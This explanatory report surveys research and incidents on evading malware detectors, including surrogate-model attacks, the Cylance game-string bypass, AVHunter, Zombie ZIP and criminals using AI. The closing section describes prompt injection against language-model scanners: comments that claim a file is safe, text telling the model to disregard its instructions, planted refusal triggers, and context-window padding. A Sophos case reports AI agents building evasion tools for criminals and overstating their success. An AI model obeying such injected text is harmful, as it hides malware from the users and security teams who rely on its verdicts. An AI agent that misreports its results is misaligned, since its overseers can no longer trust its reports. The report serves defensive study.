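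An attacker who trains a surrogate on a product's verdicts still risks being noticed, since thousands of scans may attract attention. But the attacker can scan ordinary files, which presumably reveal much less about the planned attack than a series of half-disguised malware samples would. Training the surrogate on separately labelled data, as Šrndić and Laskov did, removes the need for those scans.

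### Searching without a copy

An attacker can also search for evasive files by querying the target directly, without a surrogate. Anderson and colleagues tried this in 2018, using only the target's verdicts and reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. The actions were changes to a Windows program that were supposed to preserve its behaviour. The agent received a reward only when the target classified the result as benign. It could make up to ten changes to each file and 50,000 in total during training.

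The target was a model built from decision trees and trained on 100,000 files, with a false positive rate of about 1%. The researchers trained four agents on different kinds of malware and tested each on 200 new files, leaving out those that the target already missed. They then repeated the test with random changes instead of an agent. The agents' evasion rates, with the rates for random changes in parentheses, were 24% (23%) on a general collection, 19% (18%) on adware, 12% (9%) on ransomware and 10% (9%) on a family of viruses called Virut.

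With at most 200 files in each test, differences of one to three percentage points could easily be due to chance. In most of the tests, the agent needed fewer changes than the random method when it succeeded, so it may have learned something, but it evaded the target only slightly more often. The results may also overstate what a real attacker could achieve. The agent was given the same file features that the target uses, which a real attacker might not know, and when the researchers ran ten of the evasive files from the general collection, only eight worked properly.

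Anderson and colleagues also uploaded modified files to VirusTotal to see whether the evasion carried over to commercial engines. For the general collection, the median number of engines that detected a file fell from 54 out of 65 to 26. Random changes reduced the median even more, from 54 to 16, so the drop can't have depended on anything the agent had learned from its target. Many engines failed to recognise altered files, at least in the versions that VirusTotal runs, which are not the vendors' full products.

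### Imitating antivirus products

Rigaki and Garcia measured how closely an attacker can copy a classifier from verdicts alone and how much the copy helps with evasion. They tested three published research models and four unnamed commercial antivirus products. One research model came from the EMBER dataset and the other two from SOREL-20M, a collection of features from 20 million files.

The best surrogates reached 97.8% to 99% detection agreement with the research models, using less than 4% as much data as the original training sets contained. For the EMBER model, trained on 600,000 files, agreement levelled off after about 13,000 queries. The best type of surrogate received each file's true label as an extra input, so it only had to learn where the target was wrong. Needing the label makes it useless as a malware detector but not to an attacker, who already knows which files are malicious.

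The attackers' choice of data also mattered. When Rigaki and Garcia copied the SOREL models using files from EMBER, which overlaps little with SOREL, the best agreement between the copies and the originals fell from about 99% to 96%.

Antivirus products were harder to copy. Their features are secret, and any verdict may come from a signature or another check instead of the trained model. The researchers kept the products offline and sent each one at most 4,000 queries. A standard neural network trained only on those verdicts agreed with the products on 56% to 83% of files, depending on the product and how the researchers chose the queries. When they added a large public collection of labelled feature vectors to the training data, the best agreement rose to between 97% and 99%. The added data required no queries, but its labels were not the products' verdicts, so much of the improvement probably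 came from training the surrogate to recognise malware in general.

The researchers then ran two published evasion attacks on the surrogates and scanned the resulting files with the real products. The table shows detection rates for the attack that was more effective overall. Each range covers four types of surrogate.

| Product | Original files, offline | Modified files, offline | Original files, online | Modified files, online |
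|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 89% | 56–58% | 89% | 58–60% |
| AV2 | 100% | 97–99% | 100% | 98–99% |
| AV3 | 77% | 47–49% | 99% | 82–83% |
| AV4 | 82.5% | 76–78% | 99.9% | 99.7–99.9% |

Three of the four products missed some of the original files when offline, so the attack's effect is best measured by the drop in detection. AV3, for example, missed about half of the modified files offline, but it had already missed 23% of the originals. With an internet connection, AV3 caught most of the modified files and AV4 caught nearly all of them. Only AV1 remained about as easy to evade as it was offline. The other attack lowered offline detection by at most ten percentage points on any product.

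For both research models and antivirus products, attacking the target directly produced more evasive files than attacking its surrogates. The toy example suggests that this is because evasive files tend to lie close to the boundary, and a surrogate can agree with the target on almost every ordinary file but still have a slightly different boundary. In one of the attacks on the SOREL neural network, even surrogates with about 99% agreement produced few files that evaded the network. An attacker who trains a surrogate therefore saves time and is less exposed, but evades the target less often.

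It is also unclear how much querying the antivirus products helped. Rigaki and Garcia ran the same attacks on the three public research models, instead of surrogates that imitate the products, and tested the resulting files on the products. These files evaded the products about as often as those made with surrogates, and slightly more often in two cases. The researchers still prefer surrogates because a published model can't adapt as malware changes. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. In these tests, a freely available classifier trained on similar data was nearly as useful for attacking a commercial product as an imitation of that product.

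### Combining imitation and search

The MEME attack, which Rigaki and Garcia published in 2023, trains a surrogate while searching for evasive files. A reinforcement learning agent first tries out changes on the target. The attack uses the resulting files and verdicts, together with a public dataset, to train the surrogate. It then trains the agent on the surrogate, which requires no queries to the target, and tests it on the target again. The attack uses the new verdicts to improve the surrogate and repeats the cycle.

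The targets were the same three research models and Microsoft Defender, which the researchers kept offline. Training took 2,048 queries to each target, and the final test used 300 malicious files. Average evasion rates ranged from 32% to 73% of the files that the target had detected before the changes. The EMBER model was the easiest to evade and the SOREL neural network was the hardest.

MEME evaded Defender with 59% of the files. Random changes achieved 40%, so about two thirds of MEME's success didn't require learning anything about Defender. Rigaki and Garcia also tested the same kind of agent without a surrogate, and MEME beat it by 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the target. Both agents made the same number of training queries, so this comparison isolates the surrogate's benefit fairly well. The agent without a surrogate could still evade all four targets.

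MEME's surrogates agreed with the research models on 97% to 99% of files, after far fewer queries than the 25,000 the researchers had allowed the year before. The researchers also compared which features mattered most to each surrogate and its target. For the EMBER model, nine of the ten most important features were the same. For the SOREL neural network, only four of the ten matched, although the surrogate and target agreed on 98.4% of files. If two models rely on different features to reach the same verdicts, a change that lowers one score may not lower the other, which could help explain why this network was so hard to evade.

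More recent work suggests that the attacker may not need to imitate the target at all. The agent in the REPLICANT attack on Android classifiers, described in the previous section, was trained on a different classifier from its targets, but still evaded them most of the time using only their verdicts. Its evasion rate isn't comparable with MEME's, because the classifiers differed and Android apps allow different changes from Windows programs. But the result means that a vendor that keeps its model secret and returns only verdicts can still face an attacker who has practised on someone else's classifier.

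## What happened when researchers took apart the Cylance model?

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, showed that they could get known malware past CylancePROTECT, a leading antivirus product, by adding text from a video game to the malware. BlackBerry had bought the product's maker, Cylance, earlier that year for $1.4 billion. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance claimed that the product could detect malicious files two years before they were created. The case is unusually well documented because Skylight published its analysis of the model, Cylance confirmed the flaw, and a public security body assessed the attack and the fix.

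The researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, admit in Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) that they are not AI experts. According to Ashkenazy in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the analysis, bypass and write-up took about a week altogether. They wanted to test a product that relied almost entirely on machine learning, and Cylance's was easy to download. They also tried to get CrowdStrike's, but that was harder.

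### The model came with the product

Cylance's product could score files on the customer's own machine, so every copy contained the model. The product also logged its scores, which ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most benign. An attacker therefore wanted to raise the score, rather than lower it as with s(x) in the earlier examples.

Cylance had encrypted the model, but a product that runs a model on the customer's machine must be able to decrypt it there, and the researchers found the key in the code. They had expected to spend days or weeks studying the decrypted model, but at first they didn't need the key, because they could run the product's own scoring function from a small program they wrote. They tried it on a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. The product logged a score of −852 for this file, and their program returned −0.852764,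 which is the same score on a scale from −1 to 1. They could now score any file in private, without the errors that a surrogate introduces.

They also worked out how the product computes a score. After parsing the file, it compares each property with known values, and the result of each comparison raises or lowers one or more entries in the feature vector. For example, it checks the file's date stamp against 3,523 date ranges. The finished vector v has 7,000 numbers, and three matrices reduce it to a score:

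score = g( C · g( B · g( A · v ) ) ).

Matrix A turns the 7,000 numbers into 256, B turns those into another 256, and C turns these into one. After each multiplication, Cylance's software applies a curved function, written here as g, so that the result can be more than a weighted sum of the features. The three matrices hold about 1.86 million numbers, few enough for any laptop to handle. They may simply be the neural network itself, since an ordinary network with two hidden layers computes its output in this way. Skylight guessed instead that they approximate a larger network.

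Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, gave Vice a much higher figure, 4 million features. Skylight supposed that Cylance had started with a far longer list of features and kept the 7,000 most informative, which would explain the difference.

### A clue in the list of exceptions

After computing the score, the product checked the file against a separate list of exceptions, which could overrule the model. The list had a few dozen entries, each of which described a family of programs by a central point in a feature space. If c is that point and u is the file's own vector, adjusted so that all features are on a similar scale, the product calculated the distance

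d(u, c) = √( (u₁ − c₁)² + (u₂ − c₂)² + … ).

If the distance was small enough, the file received the verdict Cylance had assigned to that family, regardless of the main model's output. Skylight assumed Cylance had added the list to correct the model's mistakes quickly.

The researchers first considered making malware look like one of the exempted programs. They gave up because the distance to those programs depended on thousands of features, some of which are very hard to change in a working file. They then looked for a small set of features with a large effect on the main model's score.

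Text strings looked like a promising way to evade the model because many of its 7,000 features depended on them. The product computed a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, of every string in a file and looked it up in a large table. Each match changed the feature vector. Strings are also easy to add, whereas reducing the number of sections takes work specific to each program. But the table contained only hashes, so the researchers couldn't tell from it which strings the model associated with benign files.

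Each exception had a name, and one was named after a popular online game. The researchers reasoned that the model had probably flagged the game by mistake and that Cylance had added the exception to stop the false alarms. If Cylance had later retrained the main model on the game's files, labelled as benign, the model might have learned to treat text from the game as a sign that a file was safe. The researchers bought the game, extracted the text from its main program and added it to their copy of Mimikatz. The score rose from −852 to +999.

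The researchers conjectured that retraining caused the bias. Their prediction came true, but it could have come true for other reasons, for instance if Cylance had trained the model on many games from the start. Permeh told Vice that Cylance might have "overestimated the goodness" of attributes the model learned from benign files, which fits either explanation. Skylight also reported in September that text from many other games worked just as well, so the exception for this one game is unlikely to fully explain the bias, although it helped the researchers find it.

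Some later accounts attribute the bypass to the exception list. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, for example, attributes it to a second model that overrode the first. According to Skylight, the list was only a clue, and the added text worked by changing the main model's score. If that is right, deleting every exception would not have stopped the attack.

### How much malware got through?

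Ashkenazy and Zini then tried the same text on the ten most common malware programs of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, and on 384 more malicious files from online collections. Vice reports that the average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63 on the scale from −1 to 1. The score for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545.

The success rate is disputed. Two of the figures come from *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an analysis by the CERT Coordination Center, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notices about software flaws.

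| Who gives the figure | Files tested | Share that passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | Top ten malware of May 2019 | 100% |
| Skylight Cyber | 384 malicious files | 88.54% |
| CERT Coordination Center, on Skylight's tests | Not specified | About 85% |
| Cylance's internal tests, as the CERT Coordination Center reports them | Not specified | 50% |

Skylight's own figures differ partly because it ran the larger test in more than one way. About 84% of the files passed at first, according to Vice, and 88.54%, or 340 of the 384, passed when the researchers added more of the same text. The figure of about 85% is probably the first result, rounded.

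Cylance's 50% is harder to explain because the company didn't say which files it used or how it modified them. Even that rate would be enough for an attacker who can use a copy of the model to pick out the files that pass. The CERT Coordination Center concluded that the attack would take little effort at either rate, since the attacker doesn't have to rewrite the malware.

### Cylance's objections and its fix

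Cylance confirmed on the day of publication that there was a problem and promised a fix within days, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*. In a fuller reply three days later, on 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied Skylight's claim that the technique was a "universal bypass". The company said it got past one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances", and pointed out that its product also had memory defence, script control and device control.

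Cylance was right that the attack wasn't strictly universal, since 44 of the 384 files still failed to pass. Its point about other components is weaker, because Skylight ran some of the modified malware on virtual machines with Cylance's product installed, and nothing stopped it. Permeh told Vice that the product did use signatures and hand-written rules, but that machine learning took precedence. That may be why the other checks didn't catch even famous malware such as WannaCry.

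The company announced a fix with three parts:

- It added controls to the parser to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
- It changed the model to detect when certain features have a disproportionate weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

Cylance didn't publish the details, but the toy model from earlier shows how limiting the weight of some features could help. In that model, eight benign-looking features took 4 points off a total of 3.8, and the malware passed. If those features could take off at most 2 points combined, the total would only fall to 1.8 and the model would still flag the file. But the limit would also apply to benign programs that need their benign-looking features to offset a few suspicious ones. Ashkenazy raised this problem with Vice, arguing that the bias towards games existed because games had been causing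 false alarms, so Cylance would struggle to remove it without bringing some of those false alarms back.

He also told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly block the known text, but that attackers would easily get around such a patch. He thought a proper fix meant choosing different features, relying much less on strings, retraining the model and testing it thoroughly. Permeh didn't expect retraining to take long. By Cylance's account, its fix did more than block one list of strings, but outsiders couldn't tell how much of the model had changed.

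Cylance updated its cloud scoring first and then sent new software to customers' machines. In September it published the result of a test it had requested from the testing firm SE Labs. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs modified widespread malware using Skylight's techniques and some others, and that the machine learning in the updated product caught every variant. The announcement doesn't give the number of files or identify the other techniques. The result is reasonable evidence that the original attack no longer worked on the updated product, but much weaker evidence that someone couldn't take apart the new model and find other features to exploit.

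Skylight reported on 7 September that the attack still worked on Cylance's home edition, but said it had been unable to check the business edition. The same day, it named the game and released the text it had used, which it had withheld until then.

That was the second time Skylight's way of publishing put customers at some risk. In July, it had made the flaw public without first telling Cylance. Ashkenazy said this was because he and Zini didn't regard it as a software vulnerability. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, accepted that the finding had merit but called the disclosure "completely irresponsible". The flaw also affected organisations that had not bought antivirus software from Cylance directly. The medical technology company BD warned customers in its *Product Security Bulletin for CylancePROTECT® Bypass Vulnerability* that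 some of its products included workstations running Cylance's software.

### Would the remaining features still allow tampering?

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific text Skylight had used from working and to make similar attacks more laborious. But it judged that the features left in the model would "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and that Skylight's method would probably reveal features that attackers could manipulate in other vendors' products too. It advised installing the patch and keeping other layers of detection in place.

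The centre based this judgement on an analogy, not on a test of the patched product. It reasoned that Cylance's model was a neural network, like the image-recognition models that researchers had already fooled, but acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. Later experiments by Rigaki and Garcia, among others, showed considerable scope for evading other malware classifiers, so the centre's general point has held up well. Neither the centre's analysis nor the test by SE Labs establishes whether the patched Cylance model was as easy to evade as the original.

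### Why this was evasion and not poisoning

Skylight changed only the malicious files that it gave the finished model to score. It sent Cylance no training files and altered none of the model's 1.86 million numbers. The model gave Mimikatz −852 without the game's text and +999 with it. Dalvi and colleagues had modelled much the same trick in 2004, with a simulated spammer who added harmless words to messages.

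The result resembles a backdoor because one fixed pattern made the model accept almost any malicious file, but no adversary had planted that pattern in the training data. Any bias came from Cylance's own decisions about which programs to train on and how many features to base on text. If the researchers' conjecture is right, the labels were also correct, since the game really was benign. Neither protecting the training data from outsiders nor removing mislabelled files would have prevented the problem.

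Public databases also treat the case as an attack on a finished model. AVID's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* (2023), in a database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies it as an "Adversarial Example" at the deployment stage. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as an "Exercise" because researchers carried it out as a demonstration. MITRE gives the label "Incident" to the neighbouring entry, "VirusTotal Poisoning", which describes an unknown party flooding VirusTotal with variants of one ransomware family.

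## How well does evasion work against current products?

Cylance's product let a learned model override its other checks, so its bypass may not be typical. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of evasion against a wider range of products, using a method called AVHunter. Like Rigaki and Garcia's method, AVHunter trains a surrogate on a product's verdicts. The surrogate also predicts which parts of a file the verdict depends on.

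### Imitating eleven antivirus products

The researchers targeted the open-source scanner ClamAV and ten commercial products, including Microsoft Defender, Kaspersky, ESET, Avast and McAfee. They ran each one with default settings and used only its verdicts. They collected 241,070 Windows programs, about half of them malicious, and set aside one in six for testing.

AVHunter first submits altered copies of a malicious file that the product detects, and records which alterations change the verdict to benign. It repeats this to find the few critical bytes that the verdict depends on. In 93.26% of the malicious files, it found fewer than 20 critical bytes.

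ClamAV's signatures are public, so the researchers could use them to check the method. For 96.64% of the malware they checked, they could identify which part of the file triggered a ClamAV signature. In 97.39% of those cases, the bytes AVHunter found overlapped with that part.

The researchers then trained a separate neural network to imitate each product. For any file, the network returns a verdict and, for every byte, the probability that it lies in a region on which the product's verdict depends. On the test files, the networks' verdicts matched the products' 97.43% of the time on average. The predicted regions contained 85.07% of the critical bytes that probing had found, yet covered only 0.05% of the file contents, or about 500 bytes in a 1 MB program. Roughly a third of the predicted regions contained none of these critical bytes, but the researchers suspect that some of those regions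 do matter and that probing missed them.

To test the predictions, the researchers used the surrogates in three evasion attacks. GAMMA, by Demetrio and colleagues, adds content from benign programs. MalGuise is another published attack, from 2024. Both are generic and received only the surrogate's verdicts. AVHunter's own attack also used the predicted regions and altered the file there, in a way meant to keep the program working. The researchers then scanned the resulting files with the real products. The table gives the results for six well-known products and the average for all eleven.

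| Product | Surrogate's detection agreement | Evasion rate, GAMMA | Evasion rate, MalGuise | Evasion rate, AVHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 96.76% | 3.92% | 6.36% | 75.01% |
| Microsoft Defender | 97.29% | 3.57% | 19.00% | 82.15% |
| Kaspersky | 98.33% | 8.86% | 26.30% | 86.10% |
| ESET | 98.17% | 35.61% | 12.52% | 85.14% |
| Avast | 97.20% | 1.83% | 5.25% | 79.93% |
| McAfee | 96.93% | 26.56% | 30.45% | 89.05% |
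| Average of all 11 | 97.43% | 9.43% | 20.87% | 83.78% |

AVHunter's attack also made smaller changes, averaging about 3% of the original file, compared with 11% for MalGuise and 345% for GAMMA.

### Why near-perfect agreement wasn't enough

All three attacks used the same surrogates, so differences in detection agreement can't explain the gap between the attacks. The earlier toy model shows how a surrogate can agree with a product on nearly every file and still poorly predict which altered files will evade it. Suppose the product flags any file containing a certain pattern, while the surrogate adds up feature weights and gives the malware a total of 3.8. Eight benign-looking additions lower the total to −0.2, so the surrogate passes the file, but the product flags it because the pattern is still there. If the attacker alters the pattern instead, the product passes the file, but the total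 stays at 3.8 and the surrogate flags it. The two would still agree on most unaltered malware, which tends to have both the pattern and the suspicious features.

Another of the experiments supports the same conclusion. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained two surrogates of Rigaki and Garcia's design on the same files. These agreed with the products on 94.50% and 94.67% of test files, less than three percentage points below AVHunter's surrogates. The researchers then made common behaviour-preserving changes to malware from a sample of 2,000 test files. AVHunter's surrogates still flagged 89.86% of the altered files, while the other two flagged only 59.46% and 62.51%. The researchers don't report the products' own verdicts on these files, so the test doesn't directly establish which surrogates matched the products better. But GAMMA and MalGuise make similar changes, and the products usually caught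 the resulting files, which suggests that AVHunter's surrogates were the better match.

The same finding makes the gap between 83.78% and the generic attacks' results harder to interpret. AVHunter's surrogates resist generic changes, so GAMMA and MalGuise may often have failed to fool the surrogate, and in other cases they may have fooled the surrogate but not the product. The published results don't separate these failures. AVHunter's attack also made a different kind of change from the other two, and the researchers didn't try that change on randomly chosen regions of the same size. Random changes did surprisingly well in several earlier experiments, so some of the 83.78% might not depend on finding the right regions.

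A further test suggests that the predicted regions did matter to detection. When the researchers copied them into benign programs, nine of the eleven products began to flag those programs, with an average false positive rate of 81.33% across the nine. These products were reacting to copied material that made up a fraction of a percent of each program.

### Patterns more than learned scores

A verdict that depends on a handful of bytes looks more like a signature match than the output of a model that adds up hundreds of features. Yang, Wang and colleagues define a product's decision boundary broadly as a set of patterns, such as signatures or rules, and cite an earlier analysis that found static checks provide most of the detection in commercial antivirus products. Learned models presumably matter most for files whose verdict depends on many bytes at once, but the researchers concentrated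 on files with fewer than 20 critical bytes, and they acknowledge that this may favour simpler detection logic. AVHunter therefore provides good evidence about how whole products scan files, but much weaker evidence about the learned models inside them.

The conditions also favoured the attacker in several ways:

- The experiments covered static scanning only, so behavioural or cloud analysis might still catch a file that passed.
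- The products put no limit on queries. Probing took about 67 queries per malicious file, so working through the roughly 120,000 in the collection would take about 8 million for each product. Rigaki and Garcia sent each product at most 4,000.
- No file was larger than 1 MB.
- The researchers checked whether the modified malware still worked on only 48 samples, and 44 of them did. If that share held for the whole test set, about 77% of the files would have both evaded the product and worked, instead of 83.78%.

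The researchers also repeated some of the tests as the vendors updated their products. They could do this for seven of the eleven, since the others were offline tools or had been discontinued. After seven months, average detection agreement had fallen by 1.59 percentage points, from 97.53% to 95.94%. This is weak evidence of stability, because the test files were the same and updates are unlikely to change a product's verdict on malware it already detects. The evasion rate of files made at the start is more informative, and it fell by only about 7 points on average and by 16 on Defender. However, the researchers worked in isolated environments, so the vendors had presumably never seen those files and had no reason to block them.

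Other studies also find evasion difficult for an attacker without such detailed knowledge of a product. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that several automatic generators of evasive malware could not consistently get past most of the top ten antivirus products, although some other engines on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. An average over all the engines on VirusTotal can therefore make evasion look much easier than it is against the leading products. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) notes that malware altered to evade one detector mostly fails against others, whereas altered images often fool several models.

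### A learned model inside Gmail

A study of Gmail gives clearer evidence about attacks on a learned component of a current service. Gmail first checks an attachment against signatures, then identifies its file type and sends it to a scanner for that type. One of the tools that identify the type is Magika, a neural network that Google had released as open source. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika with Gmail's permission in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail's version had the same parameters as the public one, so anyone could download an exact copy.

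Magika identifies a file's type, not whether the file is malicious. But if it misidentifies a PDF, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs. The version that the researchers attacked reads only 1,536 bytes, from the start, middle and end of the file. They used gradients to find the most effective changes, and altered only bytes that the file format allows to vary. Changing at most 13 bytes made Magika misidentify files 90% of the time on seven common file formats.

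Getting malware through the whole of Gmail was harder. Gmail applies separate rules based on the file extension, so the researchers had to remove it, which might make the file harder for a recipient to open. They also started from a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. The altered file reached a second account they controlled, but a single demonstration doesn't give a success rate for Gmail as a whole.

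The study also measured the advantage of having the exact model. When the target was a version of Magika retrained from a different random starting point, files made on a single surrogate with ten changed bytes fooled it 35% of the time. With an exact copy, the rate was about 90%. Attackers could make up much of the difference by training more surrogates and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Google has since changed the model in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues say that none of their attacks still work on it.

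### Zombie ZIP: evasion without fooling a model

An attacker can also prevent a product from reading a file correctly, so that no classifier examines the file's real contents. In March 2026, a researcher published a technique called Zombie ZIP, which falsifies the header that describes how a ZIP archive's contents are stored. A scanner that relies on this header reads the compressed contents as if they were uncompressed, so they look like random data and the scanner finds no malware. Six days after the disclosure, 60 of 63 common antivirus products missed malware packed in this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zombie ZIP vulnerability lets compressed malware leisurely stroll past 95% of antivirus* (2026).

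The failure occurs in parsing, before a model computes a score. The product calculates φ(x) from bytes that don't represent the program inside the archive, so even a model that scored every program correctly would miss the malware, and retraining it wouldn't help. A vendor has to fix the parser, or have the product raise an alert when an archive's header doesn't match its contents.

The 95% is the share of products that missed one technique, whereas an evasion rate is the share of files that get past one product. The archive is harmless until something unpacks it, and ordinary ZIP programs can't because they rely on the same false header, so the attacker needs a special loader on the victim's machine. Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026) notes that security software can still detect the loader, as well as any known malware once the loader has unpacked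 it. Tom's Hardware is less optimistic about detecting the loader, because much legitimate software loads compressed data and a product that blocked such programs would raise many false alarms.

The CERT Coordination Center at first treated Zombie ZIP as a vulnerability because it mistakenly believed that standard tools could open the archives. It withdrew that assessment on 24 March in its *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026), and now calls the technique an obfuscation method. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0866* (2026) records that the entry in the public vulnerability catalogue had already changed to "rejected" six days earlier. The count of 60 out of 63 is little evidence of how many computers an attacker could infect.

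### What attackers do in practice

Researchers have published many ways of using gradients to fool a model, but there is little evidence that criminals use them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or other adversarial examples (inputs built to make a model err). They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. The researchers reviewed these by hand and found that most were simply unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a small number of the rest and found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

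This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The 9,000 pages were ones the detector had classified with low confidence, so they would not include a page it had confidently classified as legitimate. Phishing pages are also much easier to alter by hand than compiled programs. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Later papers make the same point, including the Gmail study and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection. Both cite the 2023 work, so they add little independent evidence.

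Attackers may avoid gradients to save time, effort or money. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 competition in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing and used no automated attack. A criminal who cares more about time than about queries might well prefer the third-place team's approach. Research papers rarely measure the money or effort an attack takes. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that the researchers found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the human effort.

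Ransomware groups can often switch off the security product instead, which is easier than evading it. The usual target is endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors what programs do on a machine. According to Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks* (2026), the security company ESET has tracked nearly 90 tools for disabling it. Attackers like these tools because they provide a short, reliable period in which to encrypt the victim's files, without having to keep modifying the malware to avoid detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *GentleKiller Framework Disables Victims' Security Software* (2026) reports that one gang supplies its partners with a tool that targets about 48 security products. However, these tools typically need high privileges on the machine. Detection still matters at the earlier stages, because the attacker must first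 break in and get the disabling tool past the product.

Some criminals systematically test malware against real products. In June 2026, the security company Sophos described a lab it found when an unfamiliar machine, registered under a customer's account, set off alerts for malicious files in a test folder. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes separate virtual machines for testing malware against the Sophos and CrowdStrike products, and a third without EDR software for comparison. The lab also tested against Microsoft Defender. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set rules for several others. The agents read published security research, extracted techniques, tested them in the lab and reported the results. The operation produced nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 evasion techniques. Sophos linked the operation to known ransomware and data theft.

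The agents reported a high failure rate at first and almost universal success after repeated revisions. Sophos found that the recorded test output didn't necessarily support that claim, and said the reason was unclear. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, later suggested that hallucination by the language models probably played a part, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*. People reviewed the work and decided what to try next, and the malware itself contained no AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* notes. The case is good evidence that criminals now use AI to speed up trial and error against real products, but it isn't good evidence that the resulting tools work.

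The lab did not need a surrogate or gradients, because its operators could install the products and test against them. This gave them the actual verdict of the whole product, including its behaviour monitoring, but it also exposed the lab to Sophos.

Such cases were rare in Sophos's own records. In *Fake AI, real malware*, Sophos reviewed a year of customer incidents up to June 2026 and identified 38 that involved AI. In 35, the attackers exploited AI products or brands, mostly by disguising malware as AI software. In the other three, the attackers appeared to have used AI to build their tools, with a person in control. Sophos had no confirmed case of an AI agent running an attack with minimal human involvement. This may be changing. In November 2026, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described a ransomware attack in which a person did part of the work and an AI agent did the rest, the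 first of its kind that the security company Bitdefender had investigated.

Malware authors have also begun developing techniques to obstruct or defeat AI analysis (Fetterman, 2026, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*).

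## Can a language model that reads code be evaded in the same way?

An attacker can also evade a language model by changing only the malicious file, without access to the training data or a copy of the model. The condition for success is the same as for any other malware classifier. But because a language model reads text, the attacker can try to tell it what to conclude or stop it from reaching a conclusion.

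### How a language model judges a file

Many software teams now use a language model to check suspicious packages before trusting them, according to *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026), an article from the security company JFrog. A package is code bundled for other programmers to reuse, and npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The scanner sends the model a prompt with instructions to act as a malware analyst and say whether a file is dangerous, followed by the file itself. The model returns a verdict, usually with an explanation. Cohen says that models are better than static rules at interpreting obfuscated code and explaining what it does.

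Companies use language models on other kinds of code too. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that audits the scripts customers run on its network. Compiled programs are harder to analyze because they contain machine code instead of readable source. For these programs, the model usually works as an agent that runs analysis tools, reads their output and decides what to examine next.

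The meaning of the video game text that got malware past Cylance's product didn't matter, because a feature-based classifier receives only numbers. A language model receives the text itself, in the same stream as the scanner's instructions. It can't reliably distinguish the instructions from the file, so it may follow an instruction that the attacker wrote. Cohen compares this attack, called prompt injection, to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a user's input as if it were a command.

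Adding the text is also easy. In a script, the attacker can put it in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program, so the malware still works.

Hostile text can work in three ways:

- It can claim that the file is safe, so that the model returns a benign verdict.
- It can provoke a refusal, so that the scanner gets no verdict. Many services put a guardrail around the model, a separate safety layer that checks inputs and outputs for dangerous subjects and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one.
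- It can fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, before the harmful part of the file begins.

### What malware authors have tried

The earliest attempts claimed that the code was safe. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a malware sample that looked like an experiment and contained text telling AI models to disregard their instructions. The attack failed against some models. Koi Security found an npm package that posed as an add-on for a popular code checker and contained unused text vouching for the code. According to The Hacker News (2025), a user uploaded the package in February 2024 and it reached 18,988 downloads. The download count doesn't show that the text fooled a scanner. Koi's own scanner flagged the package because of the text.

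In June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Python packages that steal passwords and access keys from software developers. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports that the main malicious file begins with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material that violates AI safety policies. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* says this material concerned nuclear and biological weapons. Socket thinks the comment could make a poorly designed scanner refuse, become confused or reach a verdict too early.

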